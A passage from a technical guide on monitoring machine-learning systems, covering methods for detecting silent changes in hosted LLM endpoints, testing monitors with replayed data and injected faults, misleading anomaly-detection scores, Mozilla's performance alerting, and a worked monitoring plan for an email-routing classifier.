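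The test prompts have to take the same route as users' requests. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product caused the problems and that the API and the model's weights were unaffected. Test prompts sent straight to the API would not have revealed these changes. One change was an instruction to be less wordy, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16 and removed four days later because it hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

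Even an unchanged model gives varying answers to the same prompt. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at temperature zero it should always pick the most probable one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that hosted models still vary at temperature zero because servers process requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and the batch size slightly changes the results of the arithmetic. In one test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different completions.

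This noise is part of normal operation, so the baseline has to include it. A baseline collected within one minute covers only one level of load, so outputs from a busy afternoon may look like those of a new model. Spreading the baseline requests over several days and all hours is safer.

### Comparing whole completions

Model equality testing needs only the text the API returns. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect completions of the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, and test whether both sets come from the same distribution. For an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the reference can be a copy the operator runs. For a closed model, the reference has to be the API's own earlier output, so the test can show only that something has changed since that output was collected.

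The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, described in the section on window tests. Its similarity measure counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If each word is one token, "It opened in 1932" and "It opened in 1923" match in three positions. "It opened in 1932" and "It first opened in 1932" match in only one, because the extra word shifts every later word by one position. The measure is crude, but it worked better on small samples than the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried.

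With 25 prompts, an average of ten completions per prompt and a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected quantised and watermarked versions of five models with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its model's text.) It was much less likely to detect the mildest quantisation, from 32 bits per weight to 16. It always detected the replacement of one model with another, except for some swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

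*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a hosted model for changes every few hours. At each check, it sends 800 requests for very short answers, converts the answers to vectors and compares them with a baseline. In controlled tests, it detected three kinds of change at the next check: a new model version, different serving software and quantisation. A reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect.

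### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Log-probability tracking needs an API that returns token probabilities, but it gets more information from each request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. The API also returns the natural logs of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values fluctuate from request to request, so the method averages them over a batch of requests and compares two batches:

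S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two batches, and n is the number of different tokens seen. If three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −2.40 in one batch and −0.53, −1.14 and −2.43 in the next, S is 0.04. The monitor checks whether that is unusual by comparing it with the values of S from random splits of the pooled requests, as in the maximum mean discrepancy test.

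A model's reply to "x" can reveal a change in, say, its legal advice, because fine-tuning and quantisation usually alter nearly all the weights, which affects its output probabilities on every prompt. For example, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and could detect the change in its continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the 710 endpoints that responded through the gateway OpenRouter returned them, where an endpoint is a particular model served by a particular provider. A provider can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens per request for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

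### Prompts on the border between two tokens

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for APIs that return only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable reply. At low temperature, a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are plausible. The model gives each a score, and d is A's score minus B's. At temperature T, the probability of A is

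p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Now suppose an update raises d by 0.01. On an ordinary prompt, d goes from 2.00 to 2.01. On a border prompt, it goes from 0 to 0.01. The probability of A changes as follows:

| Temperature | Ordinary prompt | Border prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% to 88.2% | 50% to 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 100% to 100% | 50% to 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 100% to 100% | 50% to 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 100% to 100% | 50% to more than 99.9% |

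The operator would need hundreds of thousands of replies to detect the change on the border prompt at temperature 1, but only a handful at temperature 0.001. On the ordinary prompt, lowering the temperature makes the change harder to detect.

For a small change g in the score difference, the strength of the evidence in one reply is

p(1 − p) g² / T²

which is the squared change in probability divided by the variance of a single reply. Lowering T shrinks the denominator in both cases. On the ordinary prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than T², so the evidence vanishes. On the border prompt, p(1 − p) stays at one quarter and the evidence grows without limit. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version of this result for any number of tied tokens.

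Computers store the scores with limited precision, which rounds some to the same value and creates exact ties that should otherwise almost never occur. Ordinary noise can also tip a near-tie either way. B3IT therefore finds border prompts by sending short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, it found at least one border prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token it produced was not visible. A border prompt for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be one for a different model, so the operator will probably have to search again after a change.

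### How small a change the tests can detect

TinyChange is a benchmark that makes graded changes to open-weight models. It fine-tunes them for between one step and several hundred, sets a share of the weights to zero or adds random noise to them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built it and tested three methods on 290 altered versions of five models, with ten replies per prompt:

| Method | AUROC | Smallest share of weights removed at an AUROC of 0.9 | Cost per year |
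|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals for the last two AUROCs overlap, so the large difference in cost is better established than the difference in overall accuracy. The costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and, judging by the token counts, cover one request per prompt per hour. At that rate, collecting ten replies to a prompt takes ten hours.

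Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the weights. After one step on one model, LoRA had changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

The B3IT study used nine models and extended the benchmark to even smaller changes, so its AUROCs are not directly comparable with those above. With five border prompts and three replies to each, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking did slightly better than B3IT, so it is the better choice where the API returns probabilities.

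An operator can't work out from these AUROCs how often B3IT will raise a false alarm. Its simplest rule flags a change if a token from the baseline is missing from the new replies, or the reverse. When two tokens are equally likely, three replies are identical a quarter of the time, so this rule has a 25% false-positive rate on one prompt and about 76% across five. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the change in token shares over the prompts. Changing the simple rule to require three identical replies on all five prompts lowers its false-positive rate to 1 in 1,024. Hourly checks would still raise eight or nine false alarms a year, so an operator should wait to see whether a result persists before acting on it.

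### Changes found in live services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models with the weights that Meta had published. Using a test with a false-positive rate of 1% per endpoint, they found that eleven differed. Some endpoints were further from the published weights than a different company's model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints every hour, for up to several months each, and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's, which averages out the daily cycle in server load. They flagged a change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. No provider confirmed a specific change, but Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The count could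 include infrastructure changes, and it probably leaves out small changes because the threshold was strict.

B3IT detected eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, counting only those with at least four stable days before and after. Public records support one of them. Together AI had announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. An operator who hadn't read the changelog could have been using a different model without noticing.

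In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, and they received direct confirmation that the company had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In November, DeepInfra's endpoint for one model triggered an alarm at nearly every check, while the model developer's own endpoint triggered none. Such frequent alarms do little to help find a particular change. The operator could move to a steadier provider or use a longer baseline that includes the instability, but would then miss small changes with the longer baseline.

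### When only some requests change

A provider may send only part of the traffic to a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and describes the resulting output distribution as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

where P is the distribution of the advertised model's answers, R is that of the substitute and ε is the share of requests that the substitute handles.

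Dilution makes a change much harder to detect. Suppose the advertised model answers a border prompt with A half the time and the substitute always answers A. If ε is 16%, the peak share in Anthropic's routing error, A's overall share rises only from 50% to 58%. Detecting that rise with 80% probability, at a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 300 replies. At the initial share of 0.8%, 15 test requests have an 11% chance of producing at least one affected reply. Anthropic also kept follow-up requests on the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none. An operator whose test requests always reach healthy servers could miss the problem.

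### What a detected change says about quality

A change in the output distribution can be harmful or harmless, like a shift in the inputs. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between two output distributions explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs had very different outputs because both models nearly always failed, but in different ways. Log-probability tracking also raised an alarm on an endpoint where the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

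Checking the configuration instead of the output doesn't solve this. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tests a check that compares a digital fingerprint of a system's declared components with a stored one. Rewording the system prompt made the check fail, although every decision stayed the same. The check still passed when the temperature was changed or an instruction was inserted through a template. Neither the temperature nor the template was a declared component, and these changes altered between 33% and 78% of the outputs.

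Hardware changes can also be harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's responses can change significantly with the number and version of the chips it runs on. In models that reason at length, a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that the model's answers are good. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which might leave the first token unchanged. It could also recognise the test prompts and treat them differently, though being caught would harm its reputation. And if the correct answers change while the model stays the same, as with the shop's returns policy, none of these methods will detect the problem, because they only test whether the model has changed.

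A sensible arrangement is to run an inexpensive one-token test every hour and, whenever it raises an alarm, a set of labelled tasks from the operator's own work. The tasks should closely resemble real use, since Anthropic's evaluations did not detect a decline that its users had noticed. If the operator suspects a substitution, the method in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) can help identify the new model from systematic biases in its one-token answers, without log-probabilities.

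## Testing the monitor without real failures and acting on its alarms

Without real failures, an operator can use data from normal operation to measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, but has to create failures to test whether the monitor detects them. A good test replays held-out data from normal operation, replays it again with injected faults, and saves any real failures for a single final check.

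### Replaying normal operation

The replay runs the finished monitor, with its thresholds fixed, on nominal data that nobody used for fitting or calibration. The cases should keep their original order. The most useful result is the number of alarms per week, because someone will have to deal with each one.

A short replay reveals little about rare alarms. If an alarm on the metric stream does not fire during an eight-week replay, the operator can be 95% confident only that false alarms come less often than once every 19 days. The operator can build a longer test by drawing whole days at random from the record and joining them into a stream of several hundred weeks. This preserves the correlation within each day but removes slow trends, so the test may underestimate the number of false alarms.

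### Injecting faults of graded size

To test the alarm for single cases, the operator alters held-out cases by increasing amounts, for example by blurring photographs. Blurring doesn't change what a photograph shows, so the correct answer is still known. At each level, the operator can compare the share of cases the monitor flags with the share the model gets wrong.

This comparison matters because a monitor that flags every blurred photograph raises many false alarms if the model can still read most of them. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) argue that monitors should be judged by whether they catch wrong predictions rather than unusual inputs. They note that monitors based on a model's confidence have shown promise at spotting unusual inputs but seem to do worse at spotting errors.

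To test the alarm for lasting shifts, the operator starts a fault at a random point in the replay and repeats this perhaps 200 times for each size of fault. Some of the faults should grow gradually. The operator measures the detection delay and the share of runs in which the monitor detects the fault. An alarm before the fault begins counts as a false alarm, even if the monitor would have caught the fault later.

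Tests with injected faults can make a monitor look more reliable than it is if its designers had those faults in mind. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a Renault classifier that inspects photographs of welds. The monitor's rules check for poor brightness and blur. An independent French testing laboratory evaluated it on 11,000 images with different amounts of only these two problems. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of the images with medium or strong disturbances, depending on the type. This is good evidence that the rules work, but the test didn't include other problems, such as a dirty lens or a new kind of weld.

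Precision in the same test was only 0.68 to 0.79. If half of the images were disturbed enough to count, the monitor wrongly flagged 26% to 45% of the other half.

A test is better if someone who hasn't seen the monitor's design chooses the faults, taking them from real data where possible. Emmott and colleagues recommend against synthetic data sets and want test anomalies to come from a real process that differs from the normal one. For a classifier, these could be cases from another site or from a class left out of training. The operator can also tune the monitor on one family of faults and report its results on another.

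Even a few real failures are useful for the final check, but they are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the monitor catches ten out of ten real failures, the operator can be 95% confident only that it detects at least 74% of such failures. If the operator then changes the threshold because of these results, they need new failures for the next check.

### Scores that reward random alarms

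Many studies of time series use point-adjust scoring, which treats a whole fault as detected if the monitor flags at least one moment of it. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to make someone look. The method then computes F1 from the adjusted counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of faulty cases flagged, FP the number of good cases flagged and FN the number of faulty cases missed.

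Suppose a series has 20 cases and a fault affects cases 11 to 18. One monitor flags two cases at random, 3 and 14. Another reacts to the fault and flags cases 13 to 18.

| Monitor | F1, case by case | F1, point-adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Reacts to the fault | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The random monitor caught one of the eight faulty cases, but point-adjust scoring counts all eight as caught. Longer faults inflate the score more. A monitor that flags 10% of cases at random has a 57% chance of flagging at least one case in a fault eight cases long, and a 99% chance in a fault fifty cases long.

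Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, compared more than 20 scores on random alarms and on four real detectors. These are the average results for five of them:

| Score | Random alarms | Real detectors |
|---|---|---|
| F1, case by case | 0.057 | 0.690 |
| F1, point-adjust | 0.433 | 0.842 |
| Point-adjust with minimum coverage | 0.077 | 0.741 |
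| Point-adjust with a time limit | 0.155 | 0.728 |
| Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB) | 0.293 | 0.297 |

The minimum-coverage version counts a fault as detected only if the monitor flags a certain share of it. With a minimum of 50%, the random monitor in the example would score zero. But this version unfairly penalizes a change detector that raises one alarm and then stops. The time-limit version suits such a detector better because it only requires an alarm soon after the fault begins. The NAB score also rewards early detection, but it hardly distinguished real detectors from random alarms.

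Another misleading figure is the F1 at the best possible threshold, which an operator can't find without labelled failures.

Three measures are more useful to most operators than any single score: false alarms per week, the share of injected faults detected within a time limit, and the detection delay. False alarms can be counted in a way that reflects the work they cause. For example, one score in Yang and colleagues' review counts all false alarms in the same time window as one, since a reviewer can often dismiss them together. If reviewers can check only 50 cases a week, the operator should measure precision among the 50 highest-scoring cases.

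### Comparing the monitor with a trivial rule

Every test should compare the monitor with a simple rule, such as flagging the longest inputs, set to the same false-positive rate. For the airline agents described earlier, counting steps worked almost as well as reading the model's activations.

Emmott and colleagues compared eight detectors with a simple rule that scores each case by its distance from the average. The isolation forest, the best detector overall, had an AUROC about 11% higher than the rule's. Five others were 6% to 8% higher than the rule, and the two boundary methods, the one-class SVM and SVDD, were lower. If the comparison had used only four of the 19 source data sets, a different detector would have won, and which one depended on the performance metric. A monitor that beats the simple rule on only one kind of injected fault may therefore have done so by chance.

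### Choosing a detector without labels

An operator with several candidate detectors can rank them by how well they find injected anomalies. *RAMSeS* (Abdelmaksoud, Ding and colleagues, 2026) automates this for time series. The system adds anomalies to copies of the data, so the abnormal points are known. These anomalies include random noise, values just beyond the usual variation, and borderline cases generated by a neural network. Another part of the system tries the detectors on successive stretches of data and gradually concentrates on those that do best.

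RAMSeS then merges the rankings according to how often each detector ranks above each of the others. The printed formula gives the highest score to the detector that loses most often, so its direction is worth checking before implementing this step. Separately, RAMSeS searches for a good combination of detectors.

On 250 single-variable series, RAMSeS had an average F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for an older selection method. On 27 series from computer servers, it scored 0.89 compared with 0.80, and on 18 series from water pumps both scored 0.86. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues tuned the system's settings on a fifth of the series from these same collections, so it may do worse on other data.

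The method assumes that a detector which finds the injected anomalies will also find real ones, and the researchers' example shows how this can fail. In one pump series, the water flow dropped from 32 litres a minute to 3.2. The tests with injected anomalies had favoured a local outlier factor detector, but it missed this fault and had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.87 for the combination of four detectors.

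Injected faults are therefore good for discarding detectors that miss even large problems. Small differences among the remaining detectors are weak evidence of which is best, so it is safer to keep two that work differently than to trust the top-ranked one.

### Evidence from Mozilla's alert system

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, uses an alert system for a similar problem outside machine learning. The system regularly measures the speed of Mozilla's software and looks for lasting changes. It compares 12 to 24 measurements from before a software revision with 12 from that revision onward, and raises an alert if the t-statistic is above 7 and the average has changed by more than 2%.

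*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of these alerts, which Mozilla combined into 3,912 groups. Engineers judged 56.3% of the groups real and 12.5% false, and left 31.2% unresolved. In 6.8% of the groups, an engineer added an alert by hand, which suggests that the system missed a change.

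To measure misses more thoroughly, eleven Mozilla engineers marked the changes in 174 series of measurements. They often disagreed, and no other engineer supported 22% of the marks. Besbes and colleagues then tested 25 methods and 15 voting schemes, counting a detection as correct if it was within five positions of a mark. The table shows some of the results, with tuned settings for all but the first two rows:

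| Method | Precision | Share of changes found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alert | 1.000 | 0.268 | 0.407 |
| Mozilla's current method | 0.992 | 0.577 | 0.706 |
| CUSUM | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.313 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.731 | 0.677 | 0.671 |
| E-Divisive, used at MongoDB | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.740 |
| At least three of four offline methods agree | 0.864 | 0.753 | 0.784 |

A method that never raises an alert scored as well as or better than every online method except Bayesian online detection. To avoid dividing by zero, the scoring counts the start of each series as a correctly detected change, so a method that raises no alerts gets perfect precision. This also raises the precision of other methods that seldom raise alerts, which may partly explain why Mozilla's method had 99.2% precision in the test when at least 12.5% of its alert groups in service were false. Another possible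 reason is that the test series came from Mozilla's most reliable measurements.

Despite its poor result, CUSUM may still be good at monitoring a model against a fixed baseline. The engineers marked about six changes per series, and each can create a new normal level, so the baseline in this test may not have stayed fixed. The scoring also counted an alarm more than five positions late as both a miss and a false alarm, while a typical CUSUM takes about ten observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

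Voting gave the best results, but Besbes and colleagues chose the settings on the same 174 series they used for scoring, so the tuned figures are somewhat optimistic. One method's F1 was 0.618 with default settings, 0.728 with the best settings shared by all series, and 0.835 with the best settings for each series. The four offline methods analyse the stored series as a whole, so they are more useful for locating a change after an alarm than for raising the alarm.

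Putting a voting system into service revealed further problems. A senior engineer pointed out that the margin of five revisions covered a full day of measurements, so the system could merge two separate changes into one alert. The team reduced the margin to one revision. Rounding also made some tests return p-values of exactly zero for several neighbouring revisions, which caused repeated alerts. An operator should therefore repeat the replay on the exact version that will go into service.

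### From an alarm to a decision

When Mozilla's system detects a possible change, it repeats the measurements and tests the revisions that the regular schedule skipped. This reduces noise and helps identify the revision responsible. A model's operator can similarly rerun stored nominal cases through the system. If their scores have changed, the model or the software around it has changed; otherwise, the incoming cases are probably different.

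The next step is to locate the change. A change point model can estimate when it began, and the operator can compare that time with the log of software releases and configuration changes. Breaking the metric down by site, device or type of user may show that only part of the traffic is affected, in which case the operator can restrict the response to that part.

| Response | When it fits | Main limitation |
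|---|---|---|
| Human review | Isolated unusual cases | Reviewers have limited time |
| Fallback to a simpler system or a person | Errors cause harm quickly | The fallback may be unsafe or much slower |
| Rollback to the previous version | The problem began with a release | It doesn't help if the world has changed |
| Retraining | The inputs or correct answers have changed permanently | It takes time and needs new labels |

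The fallback needs testing too. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control to a human driver can be dangerous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Switching to a backup sensor is sometimes better. They also suggest storing flagged cases and labelling them later for retraining. The operator should add a random sample of other cases, because flagged cases alone would not represent the cases the model handles.

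Whether to act before confirming an alarm depends on its precision and the cost of delay. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that acting now would prevent and C the cost of acting. Acting immediately is worthwhile if

p × H > C

If stopping a robot costs €50 and a collision would cost €10,000, the robot should stop even if only one alarm in 100 is real. If withdrawing a credit model for a day costs €20,000 and a day of bad decisions costs €30,000, immediate withdrawal makes sense only if more than two-thirds of alarms are real. Otherwise, the operator should confirm the alarm first.

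The operator should log every alarm with its score, the threshold, the model version, the context, what the reviewer found, the response and the time spent. The operator needs the reviewer's finding to calculate precision, which was not possible for the one-third of Mozilla's alert groups that remained unresolved. The time matters because one false alert at Mozilla took an engineer about four working days. The operator can also use the real failures in the log to test the next version, and consider the harmless cases when renewing the baseline.

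A log of alarms doesn't record the changes a monitor missed. Mozilla's engineers added alerts by hand to only 6.8% of the groups, yet the current method missed about 42% of the changes in the marked series. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a monitor is working, so the operator also needs to check a random sample of unflagged cases.

### A plan for one classifier

Suppose a company uses a classifier to route 1,000 customer emails a day to its departments. In an eight-week trial, the departments reported every misrouted email, which came to 2% of all emails. The team uses the first four weeks to fit the detector, the next two for calibration and the last two for testing. The baseline for the stream uses all emails from the first six weeks, including the misrouted ones.

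The alarm budget is about 70 false alarms a week on single emails and one every ten weeks on the stream.

| Check | Alarm rule | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score of each email | Above the 100th-highest of 9,999 calibration scores | 69 |
| Average confidence of each 50 emails | CUSUM reaches 0.049 | 0.05 |
| Average feature distance of each 50 emails | CUSUM reaches 6.1 standard deviations | 0.05 |
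| Labels for 20 random emails a day | Betting stake reaches 100 | At most a 1% chance of ever having one |

The first threshold flags 1% of the 6,860 correctly routed emails in a week. The confidence averages have a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.008 in the trial. To detect a drop of one standard deviation, the team computes

C = max(0, previous C + 0.916 − average)

The threshold of 0.049, or 6.1 standard deviations, gives a false alarm about every 20 weeks and a detection delay of about 625 emails, or 15 hours. The CUSUM on feature distance detects increases in the same way. If the baseline mean is off by one standard error, false alarms could come every 14 weeks, so the team checks both rules on resampled days from the trial.

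The betting monitor tests whether the error rate is above 3%, to allow for some uncertainty in the trial's 2% estimate. It needs about 90 labels (four to five days) to detect a rise to 10%, and about 380 labels (19 days) to detect a rise to 6%.

Before launch, the team mixes in emails meant for a department the classifier has never seen, at 5%, 10% and 20% of the traffic, and records how long detection takes. The final check uses the 280 misrouted emails from the last two weeks of the trial. If the detector flags 84 of them and a rule that flags the longest 1% of emails catches only 14, the detector is worth keeping. It would raise about 42 correct alarms and 69 false ones a week, a precision of 38%. Including the 140 random checks, staff would read about 250 emails a week, which would take around four hours at a minute each.

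A person reroutes each flagged email if necessary. An alarm on the stream needs confirmation before anyone acts on it, because the two CUSUMs together cause about five false alarms a year. If two harmful shifts occur in a year and the monitor catches both, 28% of these alarms are real. Sorting all emails by hand costs €1,000 a day, and a faulty classifier does about €2,000 of harm a day, so switching to hand sorting immediately after an alarm would be worthwhile only if more than 50% of alarms were real.

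To confirm the alarm, the team labels 200 random emails from after the estimated change, which takes a few hours. If the error rate were still 2%, the chance of finding ten or more errors would be less than 1%. When the team does find that many, it rolls back the classifier if the problem began with a release. If the problem affects only one type of email, people sort that type by hand. Otherwise, they sort all emails by hand until the team has retrained the classifier. If the team finds fewer than ten errors, it logs a probable harmless shift and keeps the classifier and the daily random checks running.
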